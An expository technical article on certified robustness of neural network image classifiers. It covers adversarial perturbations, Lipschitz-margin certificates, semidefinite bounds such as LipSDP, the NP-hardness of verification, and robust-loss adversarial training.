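# Certified robustness of neural network classifiers: worst-case training and smoothness bounds

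## What it means to certify a classifier's robustness

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which pass the pixels through a series of layers, each a simple calculation. Training on labelled examples sets the numbers (the weights) in those calculations. A network that labels ordinary photographs almost perfectly can still mislabel one after a change too small for the eye to see. A small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier err, is called an *adversarial perturbation*. Research on certified robustness looks for proofs that limit the harm such changes can do. These proofs provide a *certificate*, a computed guarantee either that a prediction cannot change within a stated radius of the input or that an average loss (the measure of error that training reduces) cannot exceed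 a stated value.

Robustness suits this kind of proof because it can be defined mathematically. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that with such a definition we would probably not need a neural network. It is easy to write down the statement that small changes to a picture leave its label unchanged, since this requires no definition of a dog.

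### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x, a list of numbers, and gives one score per class, written F₁(x), F₂(x) and so on. The prediction is the class with the highest score. The *margin* is the highest score minus the second highest. If the top two scores are 4.1 for "panda" and 3.3 for "gibbon", the margin is 0.8. An input with a margin of zero lies on the decision boundary between two classes.

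A perturbation δ is the list of changes to the input values. Calling it small requires a measure of its size, and two are common. The Euclidean norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the size of the largest single change. The two norms can differ widely. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing every value by 0.007 gives a perturbation of size 0.007 in the maximum norm and about 2.7 in the Euclidean norm, while changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a perturbation of size 1 in both.

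The best-known example of an adversarial perturbation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. For each pixel value, they computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, then moved it in that direction by 0.007, a step that corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The original and altered pictures look the same to a person. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of a reprint in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists.

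The norm of a perturbation only approximates how noticeable it is to people. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi, 2022) also describes stickers on a stop sign that can mislead a network, even though they are plainly visible and any driver can still read the sign. A robustness guarantee for perturbations with small norms may not cover such stickers.

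### Robustness, certificates and what they leave out

A classifier is *robust* at x to radius ε if every input within distance ε of x receives the same prediction as x. The largest radius for which this holds is the distance from x to the decision boundary. A *certified radius* is a perturbation size below which a computation has proved that the prediction does not change. It is therefore a lower bound on that distance (*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, 2025) and may be much smaller than the distance itself.

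*Robust accuracy* at radius ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is robust to ε. It is usually impossible to compute. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate covers ε. It never exceeds robust accuracy on the same test set.

An attack, meaning a search for a perturbation that changes the prediction, bounds the same quantities from the other side. If it succeeds, the true radius is no larger than the perturbation it found, but if it fails, we learn almost nothing about the radius. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes two small networks that would have seemed safe if tested only with random noise. They made no errors on their training images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, after noise with a standard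 deviation of 0.1 was added. Perturbations chosen by optimisation, with an average size of about 0.06 on the same scale, reduced the accuracy of both networks to zero.

Exact verification uses a complete verifier, which either proves robustness at a fixed radius or produces a counterexample. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 hidden units. At one input it found an adversarial perturbation of size 0.05 in the maximum norm and proved that none of size 0.025 existed, so the true radius there lies between the two. At another input the proof took 6 seconds for radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, for radius 0.1. Computing a certificate can take far less time, because the certified radius may be smaller than the true one.

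None of these computations proves that the prediction is correct. If a network labels a panda "gibbon" by a wide margin, a certificate proves that it will give every nearby picture the same wrong label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that certifying correctness would require the true label at prediction time, which no current method has. Certified accuracy therefore counts only inputs that the classifier gets right.

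### The linear classifier, worked in full

For a linear classifier, each quantity above has a formula. With two classes, the prediction depends on the sign of g(x) = w·x + b, the difference between their scores, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A perturbation δ changes g by w·δ, so w·δ must cancel g(x) to flip the prediction.

How large must δ be? By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ in absolute value, with equality when δ points along w. The Euclidean distance to the boundary is therefore exactly

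|g(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

In the maximum norm, an adversary can change each input value by up to ε, and the worst attack changes every value by ε in the direction that moves g(x) toward zero. This changes g(x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the distance to the decision boundary becomes |g(x)| / ‖w‖₁. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest value of Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x) divided by the norm of wᵢ − wⱼ, where i is the top class and j is any other class.

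Suppose an image has 784 pixels, every weight is 0.05 or −0.05, and g(x) = 4. Then ‖w‖₂ = 1.4 and ‖w‖₁ = 39.2, so the prediction holds under any perturbation of Euclidean size below about 2.9, but a change of about 0.10 per pixel can overturn it. The central point of Goodfellow and colleagues' account is that, for weights of a given average size, the drop in g(x) that a fixed change per pixel can cause grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

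A classifier's robustness can be certified exactly even when the classifier is hardly robust. A logistic regression model, which is linear, had 1.6% error distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s, but 99% error after the worst perturbation of size 0.25 in the maximum norm. The worst perturbation of a linear model has a formula, so these numbers are exact, and the model's certified accuracy at that radius equals its robust accuracy of 1%.

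A network can also be robust without being certifiable. Brau and colleagues give the example of a network that is hard to deceive because it was trained on heavily altered images, though no available method can prove it. A loose proof method can also fail to certify a robust network. For example, the score difference 0.5 + max(0, x) − max(0, x) always equals 0.5, so the prediction never changes. But for x between −1 and 1, a method that bounds the two max terms separately concludes only that the difference lies between −0.5 and 1.5, so it cannot rule out a change in the prediction. Low certified accuracy alone therefore does not show whether the network is fragile or the proof is weak.

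### Why exact answers are hard

Most networks in this literature use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces a number z by max(0, z). Each unit is either active and passes its value on, or inactive and returns zero. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear and the search for an adversarial perturbation becomes an easy optimisation problem. But 300 units have more than 10⁹⁰ possible combinations of states, which is too many to check one by one.

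Katz and colleagues proved that no clever shortcut through these combinations is likely to work in general. The problem of deciding whether some input to a ReLU network meets given linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Their proof builds a network out of a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of clauses, each joining three statements by "or", and asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Let 1 stand for true, 0 for false, and 1 − x for the negation of x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, a single ReLU computes

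y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 1 if any entry is 1 and 0 if all are 0. Add up the y's of n clauses, and the total reaches n exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause. A fast method for deciding whether the output can reach n would be a fast method for 3-SAT.

One step of the published proof needs a repair, but the theorem still holds. Network inputs may take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction has to exclude the values in between. The printed condition excludes none of them, because it holds across the whole range. The quantity x − max(0, 2x − 1) can be used instead, since on that range it is zero only at 0 and at 1.

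Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, noted that worst-case training is hard for ReLU networks because finding the perturbation that maximises the loss within a box around an input is NP-hard. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even for networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and only four units per layer, so depth alone can make the problem hard.

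Unless P equals NP, which is an open question, no algorithm can answer every such question exactly in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network. This limit concerns the worst case. In practice, Katz and colleagues often found that once they had fixed the state of about 10% of the units, the states of the rest followed. The limit also applies only to exact answers, so it does not rule out polynomial-time methods that certify a smaller radius than the true one.

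### Two constants that measure sensitivity

One way to get such a certificate is to bound how sensitive the network is. Two different bounds go by similar names. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function f is the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

that is, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. The *gradient-Lipschitz constant* is the smallest β for which

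‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x′)‖ ≤ β ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′,

where ∇f is the gradient, the list of slopes of f in each input direction. A function with a finite β is called *smooth*. L limits how fast the output changes; β limits how fast the slope changes.

Neither implies the other. The absolute value |x| has L = 1, since its slope is never steeper than 1, but the slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, and no finite β allows a jump. The square x² has slope 2x, so β = 2, yet the slope grows without limit and there is no global L. (Between −1 and 1 there is one, namely 2.)

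Like the absolute value, ReLU has L = 1 and a kink at zero. The exponential linear unit (ELU) removes this kink. Its standard form returns x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise, so its slope rises continuously from near 0 to 1, and its Lipschitz and gradient-Lipschitz constants both equal 1. A network of ELUs therefore has a finite, though possibly huge, gradient-Lipschitz constant, whereas a ReLU network has none unless its kinks cancel.

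Sinha and colleagues recommend training with ELUs because, if the loss is smooth and the penalty on perturbations is large enough, the search for the worst perturbation has a single maximum that gradient ascent can find. However, a large penalty keeps the perturbations small, so this approach makes only moderate robustness tractable.

### Broken defences

The systematic study of such attacks began in computer security. Brau and colleagues trace it to 2013 work by Battista Biggio and others on evading trained classifiers. That year, Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image networks. They could produce a nearly invisible adversarial perturbation for every sample they tried, and many of the altered images also fooled networks with different designs or training data.

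Researchers soon proposed explanations for this vulnerability, but these have held up less well than the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports direct evidence against the assumption behind this argument. The original and altered images usually lay in different linear pieces of the network, and the path between them crossed more pieces than a path in a random direction. Even so, the one-step attack that the theory inspired works.

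Defences fared worse, and by 2016 Goodfellow could list a dozen failed ones on a lecture slide, including added noise, ensembles of networks and error-correcting codes. Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another, seemed to be an exception because it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks that succeeded every time, so the 0.5% had reflected the weakness of the earlier attacks. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked inputs, does make networks harder to fool, but it does not rule out that a better search would find inputs that still fool them.

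Szegedy and colleagues had already pointed to a way out of this cycle in 2013. They computed an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of an image network and observed that a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, although a large one does not show that any exist.

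## Certificates from the margin and the Lipschitz constant

A bound on a network's Lipschitz constant limits how far a perturbation can move the scores, and the margin determines how far they must move before the prediction changes. Comparing the two gives a certified radius and takes only one run of the network, so nearly all the difficulty is in finding a good bound on the constant.

### The certificate and its proof

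Let the score function F have Lipschitz constant L with respect to the Euclidean norm on both inputs and scores. At an input x, let i be the top class and m the margin. A perturbation δ changes the scores by d = F(x + δ) − F(x), and ‖d‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ by the definition of L.

For another class j to overtake i, the perturbation must close the gap between their scores, which is at least m. It narrows this gap by dⱼ − dᵢ. That difference is the inner product of d with a list that has 1 in place j, −1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. The length of this list is √2, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

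dⱼ − dᵢ ≤ √2 ‖d‖₂ ≤ √2 L ‖δ‖₂.

If the right-hand side is smaller than m, no class can catch up. The prediction therefore stays the same under every perturbation of Euclidean size below

m / (√2 L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the certificate in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score by m/2 and raises the runner-up by m/2, which moves the scores a distance of m/√2. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) give the same argument geometrically in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*. The lists of scores for which class i wins form a region with flat sides, and m/√2 is the distance from F(x) to the nearest side.

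Suppose the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.2, so the margin is 0.8. If L = 1, the certified radius is 0.8/√2, or about 0.57. If L = 10, it is about 0.057.

A larger margin does not increase the certified radius if L grows in proportion. Multiplying every score by 10 raises the margin from 0.8 to 8, but it also multiplies L by 10, so the radius does not change. Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides all scores by one constant so that a network's confidence matches its accuracy. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) point out in *LiST* that it can correct the confidence values but leaves every certified radius unchanged.

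The certificate has a version for every p-norm (the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute values). If L is the Lipschitz constant with the p-norm on both inputs and scores, Brau and colleagues give the radius as

m / (2^(1/q) L), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

For the Euclidean norm, p and q are both 2, which gives the factor of √2. For the maximum norm, q is 1 and the divisor is 2L, because the top score can fall by the full L‖δ‖∞ while the runner-up rises by the same amount. A Euclidean certificate also implies a weaker one in the maximum norm. Changing n input values by c each gives a perturbation of Euclidean size c√n, so a Euclidean radius r covers changes of up to r/√n per value. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the radius of 0.57 becomes 0.02 per pixel.

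### A separate constant for each pair of classes

The factor √2 L covers the worst case over all pairs of classes. One can instead bound the Lipschitz constant Lᵢⱼ of each score difference Fᵢ − Fⱼ and take the smallest value of (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Lᵢⱼ over the rival classes j. By the proof above, Lᵢⱼ never exceeds √2 L.

A simple way to bound Lᵢⱼ uses the last layer, which is linear in most networks. If wᵢ and wⱼ are the last-layer weights for the two classes and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer, then Lᵢⱼ is at most L′‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this bound in their experiments. A linear classifier has nothing before the last layer, so L′ equals 1 and the formula gives the exact distance.

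Dividing by Lᵢⱼ instead of √2 L can make the certified radius much larger. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) compares the two divisors on networks trained for large certified radii, using the same estimation method for both. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the average Lᵢⱼ was 64 and √2 L was 420. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the averages were 11 and 23. Using Lᵢⱼ therefore increases the radii by factors of about 6.5 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10, without any change to the network.

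### The local certificate

A global Lipschitz constant has to hold everywhere, including far from the input x. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) proved a certificate that uses only the network's behaviour near x.

Write g = Fᵢ − Fⱼ for the lead of the top class over class j. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, the lead changes by the accumulated slope:

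g(x + δ) = g(x) + ∫₀¹ ∇g(x + tδ)·δ dt.

Let Gⱼ(R) be the largest length of ∇g within distance R of x. As long as δ is no longer than R, the lead falls by at most Gⱼ(R)‖δ‖₂. The prediction is therefore safe up to the smaller of R and the smallest value of (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x)) / Gⱼ(R) over all rival classes. A larger R raises the cap but may also increase Gⱼ(R), so Hein and Andriushchenko search for the R that gives the largest bound. The same proof works for other p-norms, with the gradient measured in the q-norm.

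Suppose a score difference has a single input x and equals 10x between −0.1 and 0.1, 1 to the right of that interval and −1 to the left. (The published theorem assumes a differentiable function, but the argument still holds with these two kinks.) At x = 2 the lead is 1 and the decision boundary is 2 away. The steepest slope is 10, so the global certificate is only 0.1. The slope is zero at every point less than 1.9 away from x = 2, so the local certificate is 1.9. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier would look much like this, nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them. The transitions alone would then determine the global Lipschitz constant.

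The local version takes more computation, because a global constant serves every input while Gⱼ(R) must be computed for each one. The proof requires an upper bound on the gradient over the ball. Searching for the steepest point does not guarantee such a bound, because the search can miss a steeper point, and the resulting certificate would then be invalid.

Hein and Andriushchenko derived a local Lipschitz bound for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth approximation of ReLU. Each unit's slope rises with its input, and moving x by R changes the input of a unit with weights u by at most R‖u‖₂. The slope therefore lies between two values that are easy to compute. Using the worst-case value for each pair of units gives a bound on the whole gradient. With more layers, the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation grows quickly.

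They compared the local and global certificates on networks with 1,024 hidden units. The local radius was on average up to about eight times as large as the global one, though the gain depended on the training. On MNIST, it was 1.4 times as large for a network trained without regularisation and nearly 5 times as large for one trained to keep the gradients of score differences small.

### Bounding the constant layer by layer

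For deeper networks, one usually bounds L by multiplying bounds on the Lipschitz constants of the layers. If f stretches distances by at most L₁ and g by at most L₂, then applying g and then f stretches them by at most L₁L₂. Tsuzuku and colleagues give two more rules for networks with branches. If two branches have constants L₁ and L₂, adding their outputs gives a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and concatenating them gives at most √(L₁² + L₂²). A residual block, which adds a layer's output to its input, therefore has a constant of at most 1 plus that of the layer.

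The Lipschitz constants of most components are easy to bound. ReLU, the usual smooth activation functions and max-pooling over separate patches all have constants of at most 1. Biases do not affect the constant because they cancel in the difference between two outputs. After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed factor, so its constant is the largest absolute value of these factors. Standard attention layers are an exception because they have no finite global constant.

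That leaves the linear layers. A matrix W stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by its own factor, called a singular value. The largest singular value, called the *spectral norm* and written ‖W‖₂, is exactly the layer's Lipschitz constant. The bound for a plain network is then the product of its layers' spectral norms.

Power iteration computes the spectral norm of W. It starts from a random vector u, multiplies it by W and then by the transpose Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the component of u along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value. If the two largest values are 3 and 2, the ratio of the first component to the second grows by a factor of 9/4 per round, or more than 3,000 after ten rounds, so u soon points almost entirely along the top direction. The length of Wu then approximates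 the spectral norm from below, so a certificate is only valid if the iteration has run for long enough.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix W, but for 64 input and 64 output channels of 32 by 32 values, W has over four billion entries. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, avoid constructing W. Each round of power iteration requires WᵀWu, which is the gradient of ½‖Wu‖₂² with respect to u, and standard deep-learning software computes this gradient automatically from the layer itself.

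An older shortcut rearranges the kernel into a small matrix with one row per output channel and takes the norm of that matrix. The layer's true norm can be up to √n times larger, where n is the number of kernel positions that touch the same input value, so a valid bound has to multiply the shortcut's value by √n. For a 3 by 3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, n is 9, so the resulting bound can be up to three times the true norm at every such layer.

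### How loose the product can be

For example, a network could have two linear layers, the first with matrix diag(10, 0.1) and the second with diag(0.1, 10). Both spectral norms are 10, so the product bound is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so the true Lipschitz constant is 1, and it remains 1 with a ReLU between the layers. With a margin of 0.8, the product bound certifies a radius of 0.0057, while the true constant would certify 0.57.

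The bound is loose here because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux show that the product is exact only if the activations map one of these directions onto the other at every step. They also analyse an idealised case in which each layer stretches one direction far more than the rest and these directions are random. Even the most favourable pattern of active units then aligns neighbouring layers only to a factor of about 1/π, so with five linear layers the product is about 100 times the true constant.

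To measure how loose the bound is for trained networks, they used networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, because a grid search over two inputs comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. They also tested their own improvement, SeqLip, which cuts the network at each activation layer and finds the worst pattern of active units for each cut separately.

| Linear layers | Product bound | SeqLip bound | Grid search |
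|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The true constant hardly grows with depth up to seven layers, while the product bound rises from 5 to 45 times the true value. At ten layers the product is more than 1,000 times too large. For AlexNet, an image network from 2012, Scaman and Virmaux obtained a product of 3.62 × 10⁷. A margin of 10 would then certify a radius of 0.0000002. They could not tell how much the product overestimated the true constant, because a grid search is not feasible with so many inputs.

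These networks were free to choose any weights. Layers designed for the purpose can make the product nearly exact.

### The exact constant is NP-hard

Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers. Their construction comes down to a network with a single output,

f(x) = max(0, v₁·x) + … + max(0, vₙ·x),

where the weight vectors v₁ to vₙ are linearly independent. At any input, the gradient is the sum of the vectors whose units are active. Because the vectors are independent, some input produces every possible combination of active and inactive units. L is therefore the length of the longest sum that any subset of the vectors can form. Finding that subset means maximising a convex quadratic function over the corners of a cube, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

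Upper bounds can still be cheaper than the exact constant and tighter than the product.

### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab and colleagues introduced LipSDP, the best-known of these bounds. It treats all the layers together but uses only the fact that each activation function's slope lies between 0 and 1. If a unit's input changes by a, its output changes by some b between 0 and a, so b(a − b) is never negative.

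LipSDP looks for non-negative weights λₖ, one per unit, and the smallest number ρ such that

‖d‖₂² + 2 Σ λₖ bₖ(aₖ − bₖ) ≤ ρ ‖δ‖₂²

for every perturbation δ and all values of the bₖ, where d is again the change in the scores. Since the sum is never negative for the real network, ‖d‖₂² is at most ρ‖δ‖₂², and L is at most √ρ. Both sides are quadratic, so the condition amounts to requiring that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Minimising ρ under such a condition is a semidefinite program, a type of problem that standard solvers can solve to its global optimum.

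The two-layer example shows how the weights help. With λ₁ = 0.01, λ₂ = 100 and ρ = 1, the right-hand side minus the left-hand side is

(δ₁ − 0.1b₁)² + (δ₂ − 10b₂)²,

which is never negative. LipSDP thus proves that L is at most 1, the exact value, where the product gave 100.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants that trade accuracy for speed. The one just described, LipSDP-Neuron, has one weight per unit. LipSDP-Layer has one weight per layer, and its best bound in the two-layer example is about 50. LipSDP-Network adds a weight for every pair of units and was meant to be the most accurate.

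LipSDP-Network can certify Lipschitz bounds that are too small. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with one input and two hidden units. The network approximates a cosine curve, so its Lipschitz constant is close to 1, yet LipSDP-Network accepts any positive bound. The error lies in the constraint for pairs, which applies the slope rule to the difference between two units. In the counterexample, both units have the same input weight and differ only in their biases, so their inputs always change by the same amount. The constraint then forces their outputs to change equally, although the units sit at different points of the activation curve, where its slopes differ. LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer don't contain this constraint and remain valid.

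The valid variants may be less tight than Fazlyab and colleagues suggest when they report that, on MNIST networks, their bounds almost coincide with the true constant. They used the norm of the product of all weight matrices as a lower bound for comparison, but for a ReLU network this norm can exceed the true constant. For example, the function max(0, x) − max(0, −x) equals x, so L = 1, but the norm is 2. LipSDP-Neuron also gives 2, because it lets the slopes of the two units vary independently, so the two figures can agree even when both are twice the true value. This problem does not affect the comparison with other upper bounds, in which LipSDP-Neuron was tighter than SeqLip and one other method.

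The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. On a nine-core processor, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds for one hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 units by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying their bounds, but this loosens the overall bound at every cut, as in the product of norms. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large matrix condition into smaller ones with no loss of accuracy, and the advantage grows with depth. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods based on LipSDP as much less scalable than the product of norms.

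### Dropping inactive units

An improvement that takes less computation applies the product rule locally. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) consider a ball of radius ε around the input. They use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes lower and upper bounds on every unit layer by layer, to find the ReLU units whose input stays at or below zero throughout the ball. Such a unit always outputs zero there, so it cannot transmit any change. They delete its row from the matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it, then multiply the norms of the smaller matrices.

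Deleting a row removes one output coordinate and deleting a column fixes one input coordinate at zero, so neither can increase the spectral norm. The local bound therefore never exceeds the global product. In the two-layer example with a ReLU between the layers, if the first unit is inactive throughout the ball, the remaining matrices have norms 0.1 and 10, and the bound falls from 100 to 1. If both units can be active, no rows or columns are deleted and the bound stays at 100. As in Hein and Andriushchenko's certificate, the result holds only for perturbations up to ε.

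Computing a separate bound for each input requires a new power iteration at every layer. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, the iteration took an average of 137 rounds to converge. Huang and colleagues reduce the work by skipping inputs that the global bound already certifies and inputs for which an attack succeeds. In that network, only 13.8% of the test images still needed the computation.

Semidefinite methods also have local versions. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) reports a mean certified radius 6.14 times that from the product bound, for a network whose product bound on the Lipschitz constant was 236. With that bound, a margin of 10 gives a radius of only 0.03, and an improvement of this size would raise it to about 0.18.

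### Why ordinary training leaves so little to certify

Even these better bounds rarely give a useful radius for an ordinarily trained network, partly because of the loss that training minimises. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss of a correctly classified input with margin m is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Multiplying all scores by 10 raises a margin of 0.8 to 8 and cuts the loss from 0.37 to 0.0003, but leaves the certified radius unchanged. Ordinary training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the network steeper, and no term in the loss directly rewards a boundary that is far from the data. Brau and colleagues also point out that a better estimate of L does not by itself produce large certificates.

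In Huang and colleagues' results, two ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks classified 85.3% and 87.5% of the test images correctly, but their certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) was 0.0%. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, left 41.2% and 32.5% of the images correctly classified at that radius. The attack therefore changed the prediction for more than half of the images that each network had classified correctly, and even a perfect estimate of L could not certify those images. For the images still classified correctly under attack, the networks may be robust and the bound too loose to prove it.

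On a small MNIST network, most of the shortfall came from the bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of 0.012 for an ordinarily trained network, while the nearest successful attacks had a median size of 0.97. They split this roughly 80-fold gap into three factors. The computed bound was 39.9 times the steepest gradient that their search found anywhere. Replacing this global value with the steepest gradient found near each input gained a further factor of 1.13, leaving a factor of 1.82 between the local value and the attacks. An exact local constant might therefore have certified a median radius of up to about 0.5. This figure is optimistic because the search may have missed steeper gradients. Computing the exact constant is also intractable for networks of practical size.

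Changing how networks were trained improved the certificates more than tightening the Lipschitz estimate did. When Huang and colleagues applied their local bound to a CIFAR-10 network already trained by another method with a global bound, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Using the local bound during training raised it to 54.3%. When Tsuzuku and colleagues retrained their MNIST network with the certificate built into the loss, the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, and the computed bound was now only 1.42 times the largest gradient they could find.

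## The worst-case loss around each input and its upper bounds

Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for robustness using a bound on the Lipschitz constant. A more direct approach is to look for weights that keep the training loss small even at the worst point an adversary could choose near each input.

### The robust loss

Let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a network with weights θ at an input x whose true label is y. The *robust loss* at x is the largest loss that an adversary can cause within its allowed perturbations. For perturbations of size up to ε, it is

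max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Robust training looks for the weights that make the average of this quantity over the data as small as possible:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this min-max problem central to the field, though they trace problems of this type back to Abraham Wald's work in statistics, which began in 1939. The adversary maximizes the loss over δ, and the trainer minimizes that maximum. Most researchers in this field measure δ in the maximum norm.

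A small robust loss is itself a certificate. The cross-entropy loss can be written as

log(1 + Σ exp(Fⱼ − F_y)), summed over the wrong classes j.

If a wrong class ties with the true class or beats it, its term in the sum is at least 1, so the loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. A robust loss below log 2 therefore proves that the network labels x and every allowed perturbation of x correctly. Computing the robust loss exactly is as hard as exact verification, so practical methods use a lower or upper bound instead.

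### Why the gradient at the worst point is the right one

Suppose for a moment that we could find the worst perturbation δ\*. Training also needs the gradient of the robust loss with respect to the weights, and δ\* itself changes when the weights change. Danskin's theorem shows that we can ignore this dependence. If the loss is differentiable in θ with a gradient that is continuous in θ and δ, the allowed set is closed and bounded, and δ\* is the only maximiser, then

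∇θ [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ] = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ\*, y),

with δ\* held fixed on the right. A small change in the weights may shift the best perturbation, but since δ\* was already the best choice, the shift adds nothing to the loss at first order.

Suppose g(θ, δ) = θδ − δ²/2, with δ between −1 and 1. When θ = 0.6, the maximum over δ is at δ\* = 0.6. Near this θ, the maximum value is θ²/2, whose slope at θ = 0.6 is 0.6. Holding δ at 0.6 and differentiating g with respect to θ also gives 0.6.

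Mądry and colleagues state a corollary that the negative gradient at any maximiser, if nonzero, is a direction that lowers the robust loss. This holds when there is a single maximiser but can fail when there are several. For example, if g(θ, δ) = θδ with δ between −1 and 1, the maximum over δ is |θ|, and at θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. At δ = 1 the gradient is 1, but a step in the negative direction raises |θ|. Their proof shows that the robust loss rises along the gradient, which does not imply that it falls in the opposite direction.

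Neural networks also violate the theorem's other conditions. ReLU units have kinks, which Mądry and colleagues set aside because training is unlikely to reach one exactly. More seriously, the inner search usually stops at a local maximum, and *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the search is inexact. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller set of perturbations, so its gradient is correct for an adversary confined to that set. A training step then reduces the loss at the perturbation found, but may not reduce it at a worse one elsewhere.

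The survey *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) presents the theorem for strongly concave inner problems, which curve downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so have exactly one maximiser. A network's inner problem is rarely strongly concave unless it includes a large penalty on the perturbation, as in Sinha and colleagues' method.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training searches for a bad perturbation of each training input and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the altered input. The simplest search is the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda:

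x + ε sign(∇ₓL).

This finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear near x, but it can find a much weaker one if the loss is curved. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each one, and moves any pixel that has left the allowed range back to the nearest edge. For MNIST, with ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues took 40 steps of size 0.01 from a random starting point.

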